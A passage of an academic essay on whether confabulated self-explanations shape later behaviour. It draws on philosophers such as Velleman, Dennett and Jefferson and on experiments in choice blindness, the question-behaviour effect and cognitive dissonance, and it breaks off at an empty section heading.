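De Bruin and Strijbos concede that someone who is systematically wrong about what causes their decisions is very unlikely to be right about what follows from them. To live up to a self-ascription, people need to know what makes them behave as they do and how they could change it. If Scaife is right that people understand this poorly, they will probably regulate themselves badly too. The claim in *Mindshaping and the intentional control of the mind* that intentional self-control requires a theoretical understanding of psychology supports the same conclusion.

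Josephine escapes this problem because her task is easy. She can see the pattern, and the pull of the right-hand pair is weak enough for her to overcome without knowing about it. Dan, by contrast, shouts at his children most evenings and sincerely says he does it because he cares about good manners, when the real cause is that he hasn't eaten since noon. He may decide to live up to his explanation by correcting their manners calmly, but at six o'clock he will be hungry again. His resolution will probably keep failing until someone suggests that he eat something on the way home.

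Strijbos and de Bruin give a similar example from the law. In a 2008 study, people sitting at a dirty desk judged wrongdoing more harshly than people at a clean one. If the effect is real, a court could do more for fairness by requiring tidy desks than by asking judges to reconsider their principles. Judges could not discover the effect by reflecting on their reasons, so they would have to learn about it from psychologists.

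The argument therefore works best when the hidden cause is weak or operated only once, and when the speaker can easily see whether she is keeping her word. Choosing stockings meets these conditions, but bad temper and prejudice often do not, even though people need to rely much more on what others say about their own temper and prejudices.

### Whether the statement causes the preference or is part of it

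Josephine's statement may have caused her later preference, as a friend's recommendation might have. Or making the statement may be part of what it is for her to have that preference, as making a promise is part of being bound by it.

De Bruin and Strijbos make a causal claim when they say that attributing a mental state helps to shape later behaviour, but it is unclear from Josephine's story whether her statement had any effect. She says she noticed the pattern and kept remembering it, which might have happened even if nobody had asked her for a reason. An experimenter could test this by having some shoppers examine the knit closely without explaining their choice. If they went on to buy as many patterned pairs as shoppers who had given the knit as their reason, the statement probably made no difference.

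In 2015, Strijbos and de Bruin wrote that the shopper had "constituted" her reason during the experiment. Taken to an extreme, this would mean that anyone who sincerely claims a preference has it. The neighbour who went from 5 patterned pairs to 6 would then prefer the pattern as much as Josephine does. Westfall, in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, finds the same problem in Barrett's theory of emotion. If taking myself to be sad is what makes me sad, I can never be wrong about it. He prefers the view that a society sets the standards for what counts as sadness, but individuals can be wrong about whether something meets them, just as they can mistake a forged banknote for a real one. By the ordinary standards for liking a pattern, the neighbour is wrong about preferring it.

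A milder view is that the statement is one part of the preference and later conduct supplies the rest. Josephine's later purchases can then make her survey answer the beginning of a lasting preference, without making it true that she already had that preference when she answered. Similarly, if a woman plants a rose in spring and it wins a prize in autumn, it becomes true that she planted a prize-winning rose, although nothing about the spring has changed.

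The causal reading is probably enough for the stockings case, since people can love a pattern without ever saying so. The milder constitutive view is more plausible for Alice, the vegan who announced her principles online, because living by a principle involves holding oneself to it. Someone who avoided meat only because she disliked the taste would not be doing that.

Even then, people can't make anything they like true of themselves. In *It Doesn't Feel Like Myself*, Ballesteros, Fernández-Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo (2025) discuss people who are unsure whether some of their feelings belong to them or to a psychiatric illness. They argue that people partly construct the answer, but that social norms and other people's views limit what they can say. For example, a person with depression might blame the illness for wanting to be alone, but a parent might point out that they have always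 wanted that. Ballesteros and her colleagues also report a distinction between values and plans, which people can shape, and deep-seated dispositions, which they may have to discover and accept. Josephine could help to make herself someone who values good knitting by saying that she does, but if she also has a lasting tendency to pick whatever is on the right, she may have to discover it.

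## The motive to be consistent and the harm it can do

Even if Josephine's remark about the pattern did change what she bought, it is unclear why she would live up to it. Nobody was likely to reproach her over stockings, and she may never have thought of herself as following a policy. In *Self to Self*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (2020) offers another explanation. He argues that people want to make sense of what they do, so they tend to do what makes sense given how they describe themselves. He develops the idea in two essays first published in 2000 and 2005.

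### Lecky's bad speller

Velleman starts from the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book *Self-Consistency* was published in 1945, after his death. Lecky wondered why an intelligent pupil who copes with harder subjects may keep misspelling words despite a great deal of extra teaching. He suggested that the pupil had once accepted being a poor speller as part of who he was, so that spelling well would now be out of character. According to Lecky, the pupil misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal, which is to remain true to his conception of himself.

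Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerates, since many things can make someone a bad speller or an honest person. But he would like to believe that a wish for a coherent view of oneself is one of the causes. On this theory, people want consistency as a means of understanding and predicting the world, and their own behaviour is the part of it they encounter most.

The same wish can lead someone to look for an explanation of what she has already done or, when she has yet to act, to stick to things she would know how to explain. Velleman regards these as two phases of one activity, self-interpretation. If he is right, a single motive could be why Josephine looked for an explanation when the interviewer asked for one, and why she could later most easily see herself buying the patterned stockings.

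Velleman admits that the experiments he cites support his theory only indirectly, and many of them can be explained more simply by people's desire to think well of themselves. The bad speller would be better evidence because his self-description is unflattering, but Lecky offers him only as an illustration.

### The robot that tells its own story

The essay on narration responds to Daniel Dennett, who compares the self to a fictional character. Dennett imagines a robot that produces a running story about someone called Gilbert. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with one in the story. Dennett thinks Gilbert does not exist, and that the robot's computer makes him up without knowing what it is doing. He thinks human brains make up selves in much the same way.

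Velleman agrees with Dennett that people invent the characters they play, but he points out that in Dennett's account the robot's story only follows its life and never guides it. Dennett's robot can get stuck in a closet and later write a thank-you note to whoever lets it out. A robot that clever should also be able to say, "I'm going into the closet, don't lock the door," and then go in. It would need a tendency to do what it had said, or people would look for it in the wrong place.

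Suppose one of the robot's programs is steering it to the supply closet for new batteries, while another is steering it to the library to fetch a book for a professor. If the two programs are about equally strong, the robot's tendency to do what it says can determine which one it follows. It will go to the library if it says "I'm going to the library" and to the closet if it says "I'm going to the closet", so either statement would be true. Velleman concludes that the part of the robot that composes the story really does decide where it goes.

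The robot decides by looking for the most coherent way to continue its story. After "I'm locked in and I'm getting frightened", the sentence "I'm breaking down the door" makes a better story than "I think I'll back up my hard disk". People have motives instead of programs, and they look for the action that their motives would best explain. Velleman goes further and holds that whatever makes an action intelligible is a reason for doing it. This is hard to accept in general, because a man with a bad temper may find it intelligible that he is about to shout at a waiter without thinking he has any reason to.

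The more modest claim fits many ordinary remarks. Someone pottering about the office at the end of the day says, "I'm going home," and saying so gets her to leave. Velleman calls the hero of such a story "both fictive and factual". She makes up her role as she goes along, but the story is true because she also acts it out. In full, her remark means something like "I'm going home, partly because I'm saying so", and she does go home partly for that reason.

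Josephine can make her claim to like the pattern true in this way, but not her explanation of her choice. Velleman also sets limits on what people can make true by talking. If the woman in the office badly wants to stay, she may say "I'm leaving" and remain at her desk, which he counts as weakness of will. If she was certain to leave anyway, her remark makes no difference. A robot that urgently needs batteries will probably go to the closet whatever it says, and Dan, who shouts at his children because he is hungry, is in much the same position.

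### Censure, policies and making sense

Lecky's pupil helps distinguish this motive from the ones McGeer and Frankish rely on. Nobody would reproach him for starting to spell well, and his teachers would be delighted, so fear of censure can't be what keeps him misspelling. He also hasn't adopted a policy of misspelling that he wants to keep. Frankish's Jo acts fairly because she thinks she has committed herself to a view and wants to honour that commitment. The pupil only needs a belief about himself, which he may have got from someone else.

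The three motives usually support the same action. Alice may order the vegan pizza because she remembers her friend's disgusted look, because she made a resolution, and because she would find it puzzling to see herself eating meat. Only the first two, however, give her a reason not to announce that she is no longer vegan. The announcement would disappoint her friends and break her resolution, but it would make sense of her eating meat. A person who only wants to make sense of herself can either live up to her description of herself or revise it.

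The motive to be consistent can make bad behaviour easier. Velleman discusses an example from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin, in which a boy wants to go on holiday with his friends, expects his father to object, and is tempted to lie to his parents. If he can't reconcile the lie with his idea of himself, he won't be willing to tell it. But he might find a story in which lying makes sense, perhaps that his father treats him like a child, and Velleman accepts that the boy's practical reason would then condone the lie. Velleman concedes that the process can lead to immoral as well as moral conduct. A moral theory built on it would have to explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest, and Velleman attempts this elsewhere.

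### What an invented justification can do

In *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, Summers (2016) defends rationalisation, by which he means sincerely giving an explanation of one's action that is much worse than some alternative. The explanation need not be false. A guest who leaves a party early "to see a friend" may be telling the truth, but adding that the friend is his drug dealer would explain more.

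According to Summers, one benefit of rationalising is that it helps people work out which reasons are good. Someone who says she bought a book because she likes to write in the margins is also saying that this is a good reason to buy a book, and she can act on it again. If she had said that nobody knows why they do anything, she would have had nothing to live up to or reconsider.

The other benefit is that reasons give ordinary actions more meaning, and Summers thinks an invented reason can become the real one. A man stops eating meat because his best friend has stopped, but says that his concerns are ethical. As he keeps saying so, he comes to see the force of the ethical arguments, and eventually he avoids meat because of them. By then he doesn't need Velleman's motive, since the arguments have convinced him and he might keep to his diet even if he stopped caring whether his life made a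 coherent story.

Jefferson quotes another of Summers's examples to show how the pressure to be consistent works. A man gives money to a beggar because he is afraid of him, but sincerely explains that it is good to help people in need. Around the corner he meets a second person who seems just as needy. He now feels some pressure to give again, to find a difference between the two cases, or to add a condition, such as having spare cash on him. The last two responses let him keep his money. Either might be a sensible refinement, since nobody can give to everyone, or an excuse.

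Jefferson agrees that such stories can improve people, and thinks an inaccurate one may do more good than the truth. Someone who admits she failed to stand up to a bully because she is a bit of a coward may be right about herself, but the admission could make it harder for her to be brave next time.

### How the same process entrenches bad conduct

In Jefferson's example, she walks past a beggar in the icy rain and then sees her friend stop to give him money. This threatens her view of herself as generous, so she tells herself that the beggar would only have spent the money on drugs. She now has a principle that justifies ignoring beggars, and the wish to be consistent will encourage her to apply it to the next one. Jefferson argues that the harm depends on whether the principle is a good one, not on whether her explanation is false, since the man who gave out of fear was wrong about his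 motive too.

Jefferson also describes how people adjust their standards to their behaviour when they should do the opposite. Someone tells a lie that he knows to be wrong, and then decides that everyone lies in that situation. A more serious lie then no longer seems so different from the first. She mentions a consultant who starts by overbilling his clients by amounts too small to trouble him, then charges them for more and more time he hasn't worked.

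Summers's man gives to a beggar and Jefferson walks past one, so these examples don't show that a single confabulation could lead in either direction. Suppose Ruth, a teacher, refuses to give her pupil Sam an extra day for his essay, only because she is tired and he has been annoying her. A colleague asks her why, and she sincerely replies, "It wouldn't be fair to the others."

The following week, a pupil she is fond of asks for an extra day, with no better excuse than Sam's. Ruth is about to agree when she remembers what she said. She sees that the favour would be inconsistent with being someone who cares about fairness, so she refuses. Later she writes down what will count as a good excuse and applies that standard to the whole class, including Sam. By the end of the year, she really does decide these cases by asking what is fair.

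Suppose instead that the next pupil to ask has spent the week in hospital with his mother. Ruth would once have readily agreed, but she now thinks of herself as a teacher who doesn't make exceptions, so she refuses with a clear conscience. When her colleague objects, she thinks he is asking for favouritism, and this convinces her that she is the only person in the school prepared to be fair.

Ruth appeals to fairness both times, so Jefferson's test has to cover both which principle she chooses and how she interprets it. Jefferson notes that people who praise themselves have more leeway to define good behaviour than people trying to live up to others' praise. If Ruth's colleague had called her fair, he would hardly have meant that she ignored hospital visits.

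Ruth has also become harder to correct. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* argues that rationalisation makes it harder for people to evaluate their own reasoning critically and to exchange reasons productively with others. Bortolotti sees an advantage in offering even an ill-grounded explanation, because it gives other people something to discuss and correct. If Ruth had said that she just felt like refusing, her colleague would have had no principle to argue with, although he might have asked whether she was tired, which was the right question. Appeals to people's good opinion of themselves can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that a writing task meant to draw on researchers' wish to be consistent with their ethics did not make them less willing to use questionable practices, and made them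 more inclined to rationalise doing so.

Jefferson expects the strongest effects, good or bad, when an explanation also serves as a justification. She contrasts this with the case of a woman who won't lend a friend money for a business and concludes, in a self-critical mood, that she has always envied him, when she was really just worried about her own finances. The woman has confabulated, but she hasn't endorsed a moral principle, so Jefferson sees no pressure on her to live up to one. That seems right about principles, but Lecky's pupil did not think it was good to misspell words, and on Velleman's theory his self-description still affected him. Similarly, once the woman has decided that she is envious, she may find her next envious act easier to understand and therefore easier to commit. Jefferson's remark about the coward suggests the same thing.

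### Self-descriptions that demean the speaker

Velleman sees this kind of self-defeat in people who have absorbed racial or sexual stereotypes about themselves. In recent work on mental illness, it has become an objection to trusting people's self-ascriptions by default. In the symposium organised by Fernández Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo, Almagro Holgado and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo argue that mindshaping theorists idealise first-person authority. These theorists usually defend default trust on the grounds that people couldn't coordinate if they didn't generally practise what they preached. Almagro Holgado and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo object that people also talk about minds to exclude or attack one another, for example by claiming that feminists believe in matriarchy. They conclude that some contexts, such as self-stigma, call for suspicion, or at least for suspending judgement.

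The woman with a psychiatric diagnosis who thinks she can't hold down a job is in much the same position as Lecky's pupil but has more to lose. The objection also covers "therapy-speak", in which self-ascriptions borrowed from therapy may help keep oppressive arrangements in place. For instance, a man might say he won't discuss the housework because he is "protecting his boundaries". If his wife had to accept this reason, she would go on doing the housework.

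People with psychiatric conditions may also be unsure which description of themselves to live up to. Ballesteros and colleagues discuss this uncertainty, known as self-illness ambiguity. Realists think there is a boundary between self and illness to discover. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer wrote that the guilt his patient Margaret felt during a depression was not really hers, and she described her recovery by saying, "I'm back." This way of thinking can free people from blame, as it has many women with postpartum depression. But the evidence suggests that normal and disordered states lie on a continuum, and someone who searches for the boundary can always suspect that her latest thought is another symptom. The philosopher Sofia Jeppsson therefore proposes that people partly decide where to draw the boundary, by considering what they want to identify with and what would be good for them.

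Ballesteros and her colleagues hold that other people and facts about ourselves limit how we can describe ourselves. If the choice were entirely up to the individual, nobody else could challenge a demeaning self-description. A man who is often jealous can't just declare that he isn't, but he can see his jealousy as a sign that he is possessive or that he is insecure. He acknowledges the jealousy either way, and the second interpretation also suggests something he could do about it, such as building up his self-esteem outside the relationship.

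One can therefore reply that others may contest what people say about themselves, and sometimes should. The woman's friends can tell her that she is wrong about her prospects, and McGeer already expects people to correct one another. Ballesteros and her colleagues add that people can also contest the norms behind a self-description, and that such resistance has led psychiatry to revise some of its norms.

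This works less well if the people around her share the stigma. A brother who thinks that psychiatric patients can't work will agree with her. Fernández Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo argue that "communities of epistemic resistance" are better placed to notice when a concept distorts people's understanding of themselves, because their members learn to see themselves through both the prevailing concepts and alternative ones. Some activists, for example, describe certain depressive traits as "dangerous gifts". But according to the same abstract, people who regard depression as a mark of genius may fail to see how much it is harming them. It could be hard for a community's members to tell whether its alternative concepts correct a distortion or add one.

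Suspicion also does harm, since people with psychiatric diagnoses already struggle to get doctors to believe them. The woman's friends can accept her account of how discouraged she feels and still dispute her conclusions about her abilities. They also have a reason to speak up early, because if they say nothing and she stops applying for jobs, a year without work will seem to prove her right. Waiting to see whether someone's conduct fits her words is therefore a poor way to test a claim that she can't do something, even though it is a fair way to test a promise.

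## Experiments on whether self-ascriptions change later behaviour

Josephine, Alice and Ruth are imaginary, so their cases can't show whether real people live up to what they say about themselves. To find out, psychologists have told people what they are like, asked them to predict their own behaviour, and tricked them into defending choices they never made. Some of these people changed afterwards, but the experiments differ in what kind of change they could detect.

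Suppose Josephine took part in one of these experiments. The researchers might find that her attitude has changed, because she rates the pattern more highly than before, or that her behaviour has changed, because she buys more patterned stockings. But she might only be choosing the pair she remembers. To show that she buys stockings for their pattern, the researchers would have to offer her the same pattern in another brand, or the same brand without the pattern. The claim that a confabulated reason can come to guide conduct depends on a result like that, and hardly anyone has looked for one.

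### Telling children they are tidy

Peters cites a littering experiment that Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen ran in three classes of ten- and eleven-year-olds at a Chicago school. Adults called one class tidy, urged another to be tidy and left the third alone. The researchers later handed out wrapped items and counted how many wrappers the children put in the bin. In a second experiment, on arithmetic, children whose teachers described them as able or hard-working improved more than children whose teachers urged them to be.

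The researchers measured the children's behaviour rather than their self-descriptions, and the class that had been called tidy was still tidier than the others two weeks later. But each treatment in the littering experiment was given to only one class, so differences between the classes or their teachers could explain some of the result. It is also unclear whether the children came to think of themselves as tidy or enjoyed the compliments and wanted more.

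Either way, adults described the children without much regard for the facts, and the description became truer because they gave it. This lends some support to Zawidzki and McGeer. It is weaker evidence about confabulation, since the children had not described themselves and nobody had asked them to explain anything.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which callers asked people in Bloomington, Indiana, to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Only 4 per cent of those who got this request with no earlier call agreed. A caller had first asked other residents what they would do if they got such a request, and almost half predicted that they would agree. When the charity called a few days later with the real request, 31 per cent of this group agreed.

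The predictions were badly wrong about what these people would have done if nobody had asked for a prediction. But making a prediction brought their behaviour closer to it, so Sherman called such errors self-erasing. Predicting could also make people less likely to comply with a request. Students who predicted they would refuse to write an essay against their own opinions were more likely to refuse than students who made no prediction.

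A woman who wrongly thinks of herself as someone who would help a charity says so, and a few days later she helps. This resembles the way a self-ascription can shape later behaviour. But she has not explained anything she did, so she can't be living up to a false reason she gave.

Researchers now call this the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found a small average effect. Groups who answered questions scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than groups who did not (d = 0.24). If scores follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of people who answered would score higher than the average person who did not. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from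 14 to 26 per cent, though the students may have exaggerated.

Wood and colleagues found larger effects for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and among students. They found little support for any of the main explanations. One is that the question brings an existing attitude to mind, and another is that people feel uncomfortable when they notice they have not been acting as they think they should. Sherman himself suggested that people imagine the behaviour while answering and later have that mental script ready. The tests were often indirect. For example, independent raters estimated how uncomfortable participants would have felt.

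The usual design compares people who received a question with people who did not, so it does not show that those who said "yes" acted because they had said it. In some field studies, the researchers also counted the behaviour of people who never returned the questionnaire. This is a sound way to test whether sending questionnaires is worthwhile, but a poor way to test whether people keep to their answers.

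The practical value of the effect is also in dispute. In a commentary on Wood and colleagues' review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) note that their own review reached different conclusions, and they think the case for using such questions in public health is currently limited. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, a 2019 trial, cites earlier work in which questions did more to promote healthy behaviour than to reduce risky behaviour. This may be because someone who says he will go for a walk needs only a reminder, while drinking less also requires resisting an urge.

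### Voting

Elections provide a good test because officials record who voted, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports. In a study published in 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked students just before the 1984 American presidential election whether they expected to vote. Turnout was 87 per cent among these students and 62 per cent among those who were not asked. But the experiment was small. In 2003 Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich published a replication with a larger and more representative sample, and found no evidence that asking people to predict whether they would vote made them more likely to do so.

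A much bigger experiment, by David Nickerson and Todd Rogers, suggests that saying "I'm going to vote" may do little for someone who has not thought about how to fit it in. Before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, callers asked some people only whether they intended to vote, which had no clear effect on turnout. Other callers also asked when the person would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand, and this raised turnout.

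Findings on the effect of labels have also been disputed. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that turnout was more than ten percentage points higher among people who had been asked how important it was to them "to be a voter" than among people who had been asked how important it was "to vote". Gerber and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale and found no effect. Bryan's team replied that the elections had been too uncompetitive to be a fair test, and later disputed how the replicators had analysed a further experiment.

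As often happens in social psychology, small studies found striking effects, while larger studies had weak or disputed results. The average effect of predictions and labels across many kinds of behaviour is above zero. But a single remark about oneself, made to a stranger on the telephone, seems to have little effect on whether a person later does something that takes some effort.

### Choosing the face one rejected

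Choice-blindness experiments come closer to confabulation, because people give reasons for a choice that the researchers know cannot be right. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table, but three times she used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants looked at the swapped photograph and explained why they had preferred it.

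Participants noticed about a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed odd. The researchers cite another of their studies as evidence that people who seemed not to notice were not pretending. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and in that study participants' pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they gave no sign of detecting one.

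Johansson and colleagues then showed participants the pairs again and asked them to choose a second time, without any swaps. Participants chose the same face 93 per cent of the time when there had been no swap the first time, but only 57 per cent of the time when there had been one. If they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 44 per cent, so more often than not they now chose the face they had originally rejected. They also rated the rejected faces higher when they later saw each face on its own.

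A second experiment tested whether people had simply grown to like a face they had been looking at. Twenty people held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They stuck to their original choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent among 20 others who went through the usual trick, whether or not they noticed it. Looking at the face was therefore not enough to explain the change.

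The second choice is an act, though a very small one made within the hour, and the reason given for the first may not have influenced it. A man who said "I like her smile" might choose the same woman again because of her smile, or because he thinks he chose her before. Johansson and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of believing one has chosen something from the effect of also explaining the choice.

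Other experiments suggest that merely believing they chose something can make people like it more. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too quickly to see, but the screen had shown nonsense symbols. People came to like the destination the researchers told them they had "chosen" more, although nobody had asked them for a reason and they could hardly have had one.

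How long such changes last is uncertain. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, people who had made hypothetical choices between holidays still showed the effect in their ratings two and a half to three years later. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that when people were falsely told which faces they had chosen, the effect was gone after a week. The difference may be because people seldom think again about a stranger's face but might talk about where they would like to go on holiday.

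Velleman would attribute the repeated choice to people's wish to make sense of themselves. If he is right, people who care more about consistency should change more, but according to *The right face at the wrong place*, a 2023 choice-blindness study, nobody has yet studied whether they do.

### Arguing for a political view one never held

The experiments that come closest to testing the effects of a confabulated reason are about politics. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's survey answers, asked some of them to explain the altered answers, and repeated the questions a week later.

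Suppose Elin, a student in Lund, reads a proposal to transfer control of Sweden's elementary schools from local councils to the state. On a tablet, she marks her agreement at about 80 on a line from 0 to 100. After she answers twelve such questions, the experimenter returns to go over four of them with her. The tablet now shows her mark at 25. Elin has to read the proposal aloud and say where her mark is and whether this means she agrees. If she thinks the mark is wrong, she can press a button and change it.

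The software moved two of the four answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to acknowledge their answers, while the second group also had to explain them. If Elin was in the second group and did not notice the change, the experimenter would ask why she disagreed with the proposal, and she might reply that councils know their own pupils best. The experimenter did not argue or help.

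A few minutes later, participants filled in a paper survey that repeated some of the questions. They filled in another about a week later, and the researchers told them about the trick only after that. The first experiment included 140 people. The second included 232, followed the same procedure with a few extra measures, and produced very similar results.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Their later responses to those questions stayed close to their original answers, as did their responses to questions where the software had left the answer alone. When participants accepted an altered answer, their later responses moved a long way towards it. Within minutes, about 70 per cent of these responses were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer. A week later, 41 per cent were still there in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. Only 12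 and 17 per cent of the unaltered answers had changed sides by then.

This is a considerable change for one conversation, especially as participants had spent the week among their usual friends and news sources, and nothing in the experiment reinforced the new opinion. The shift did shrink, and Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants' other political attitudes may have moved them back towards their original opinion, or that they had partly forgotten the false answer.

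Giving reasons seems to have made the shift larger. In the two experiments combined, people who had accepted a false answer and explained it had moved by about 30 points a few minutes later, compared with about 20 for those who had only acknowledged it. After a week, the estimated shifts were about 20 and 10 points, respectively.

| Altered answers that people accepted | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
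|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged only | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Acknowledged and explained | About 30 points | About 20 points |

This comparison has a weakness because Strandberg and colleagues chose at random who had to explain their answers, but could not control who accepted the false ones. People who had to explain corrected about 55 per cent of the false answers, and the others about 45 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance. But if having to explain an answer helps people with firm views notice that it is false, those who still accept it will include a larger share of people whose views were easy to change. Their views might then have shifted further even if the explanations themselves had no effect.

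When the researchers counted all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, the group that had given reasons did not shift significantly more than the other group in either experiment. But people's confidence in their original answers hardly predicted how far they later shifted, so the larger shift is less likely to have come from people with weaker views. The evidence that explaining adds something is therefore good, but weaker than the figures for accepted answers suggest.

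It is also unclear which aspect of explaining matters. In the second experiment, the researchers timed how long people spoke. People who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted did not change more than people who talked briefly. Among those who eventually corrected the answer, however, longer engagement went with a slightly larger shift towards the false answer. The researchers had the impression that these people often began to argue for the false position before realising it was not theirs. If so, starting to explain a false answer can shift people towards it even if they then abandon the explanation.

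Strandberg and colleagues favour a self-perception explanation. People often infer their attitudes from what they have said and done, much as an observer would. Elin sees her mark at 25 and concludes that she opposes the reform, and hearing herself argue against it gives her further evidence. This is close to Carruthers's view of self-knowledge. The researchers add that people may also have treated their explanations as public commitments, which is what McGeer would expect. They suggest testing this by varying how much social commitment the situation involves, for example by asking people to play a politician or an entertainer.

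A simpler possibility is that Elin remembers both her own answer and the false one, and settles somewhere between them. The average shift after a few minutes was about half the distance to the false answer, as we would expect if people gave both memories equal weight. This would still change what she says she thinks, but her argument about councils need not have convinced her.

The researchers measured only ratings and did not ask participants to sign a petition, give money or vote. Strandberg's doctoral dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, also explores effects on voting intentions, but the telephone experiments show that a voting intention is not the same as a vote.

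The researchers also did not test whether the reasons themselves had any influence. If Elin has come to care about local knowledge, she should also be more inclined to let councils run health clinics, which we would not expect if she has only picked up a negative opinion about one reform. A second survey with questions about issues like the clinics could have distinguished between these possibilities.

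### When giving reasons loosens their hold

Timothy Wilson, who ran the stocking study with Nisbett, later found that explaining an attitude can make it a worse guide to what a person will do. The blog post *Authoring choices and constructing the self* contrasts his view with that of Moran, who expects people to know their own minds by considering their reasons. Wilson thinks giving reasons often impairs self-knowledge, because people tend not to identify the real ones and their attitudes may change after they explain them.

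In 1984 Wilson and colleagues published experiments in which some people analysed their reasons before saying how they felt about something. In one, students in a relationship said how well it was going, some of them after writing down why it was going that way. Their answers predicted fairly well whether the couples were still together months later if the students had not analysed their reasons, but predicted almost nothing if they had. In another experiment, people played with several puzzles and rated them. The ratings were a good guide to which puzzles people would go on playing with if they had not analysed their reasons, and a much poorer one if they had.

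Wilson's explanation is that people tend to come up with reasons that are easy to put into words, as the stocking shoppers did, but that may not match how they feel. They then adjust their stated attitude to fit those reasons. A student who can think of only minor complaints about her boyfriend may conclude that the relationship is not going very well, although she is happy whenever she sees him. Her feelings remain, and in the end they influence whether she stays more than this conclusion does.

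If this is right, a confabulated reason can change what people say without changing what they do, widening the gap between the two. On de Bruin and Strijbos's account, the speaker would then lose authority unless she noticed the gap and addressed it.

In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues found that giving reasons could also affect what people chose. Female students picked a poster to take home from a set that included reproductions of paintings by artists such as Monet and humorous pictures, for example of animals. Of the women who had first written down why they liked or disliked each poster, 36 per cent chose a humorous one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had only rated the posters. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

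This design comes closer than most to showing that a reason guided an action. The women found it easier to say what was good about the humorous posters, and many of those who gave reasons then chose one on that basis. But their liking for the posters did not last once they had them at home.

These results need not contradict Strandberg's. Strandberg compared the opinions participants gave about policies on different occasions, whereas Wilson compared people's answers with what they did or felt when they were with the person, puzzle or poster in question. People with a real attachment to something will keep being reminded of it. Few of the Lund students can have had much contact with the policies they rated, and they were unlikely to learn during the week that their first answers had been right.

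Another difference is that Wilson asked people to analyse reasons before they settled on an answer, whereas a confabulator usually explains a choice she thinks she has already made. Someone defending a choice may hold on to her reason more firmly than someone who is still deciding what to think. Josephine also has an easier task than the poster owners, because she noticed the pattern and found it beautiful. Wilson's work suggests that she would have tired of it if she had merely thought of something to say about it.

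### Cognitive dissonance and the freedom to refuse

Much older research offers an explanation of why people would change their attitudes to match what they have said. Leon Festinger argued in 1957 that people feel an unpleasant tension, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to relieve it. A student who opposes higher tuition fees but has just written an essay in favour of them cannot undo the essay, but she can relieve the tension by deciding that higher fees would not be so bad.

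The standard test of this idea compares students who feel free to refuse to write the essay with students who are told to write it. A student with no choice can tell herself that she wrote it because she had to, so she should feel less tension and change her mind less. Researchers reported this result in dozens of experiments, most of them very small. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported an effect of d = 2.40, ten times the average for the question-behaviour effect, from an experiment with only ten people in each condition.

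Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated a version of that experiment with 4,898 recruits in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually a fee increase. The researchers first told one group that writing was "completely up to you" and simply told the other to begin. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other matters that a committee might look into.

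The students who were free to refuse became more favourable to the policy by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale, and those under instruction by 0.97, so feeling free to refuse made a negligible difference. Students who had written about something else also became more favourable, by 0.47. Arguing for the policy therefore added about half a point.

Critics replied that the students under instruction had felt too free. On average, these students rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, perhaps because participants in experiments now expect to be able to say no. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that researchers had claimed support for the theory from some earlier studies in which perceived choice in the same condition was even higher. They also listed the sample sizes of earlier experiments, most of which had fewer than 25 people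 per condition. They claim to have cast serious doubt on one of the main sources of evidence for cognitive dissonance, but not to have refuted the theory itself.

The students' feelings of tension did not fit the theory either. Students who argued against their own view did feel more conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But among the students who had been free to refuse, the more conflicted ones ended up less favourable to the policy. A defender of the theory could reply that the researchers asked about these feelings last, so students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less conflict than they had felt.

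The essay writers' views shifted even though they knew they were arguing for a position they did not hold. They had not said "I want higher fees", so nobody could have held them to it, and they had not adopted the position as a premise for their own reasoning in Frankish's sense. The simplest explanation is that people who have to think of good arguments for something find some of them persuasive. This could also be why explanations added to the shift in Strandberg's experiments. Elin may have moved further because she had thought of an argument rather than because she had committed herself to anything.

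An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking some people to explain an answer they wrongly believe they gave, and asking others to list the best arguments for the same position on someone else's behalf. If commitment matters, the first group should change more, even if both groups' arguments are equally good. Strandberg and colleagues point out that participants in older experiments on self-persuasion knew the view was not theirs, but their own study did not include a group arguing for someone else's view.

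### Acting on the reason itself

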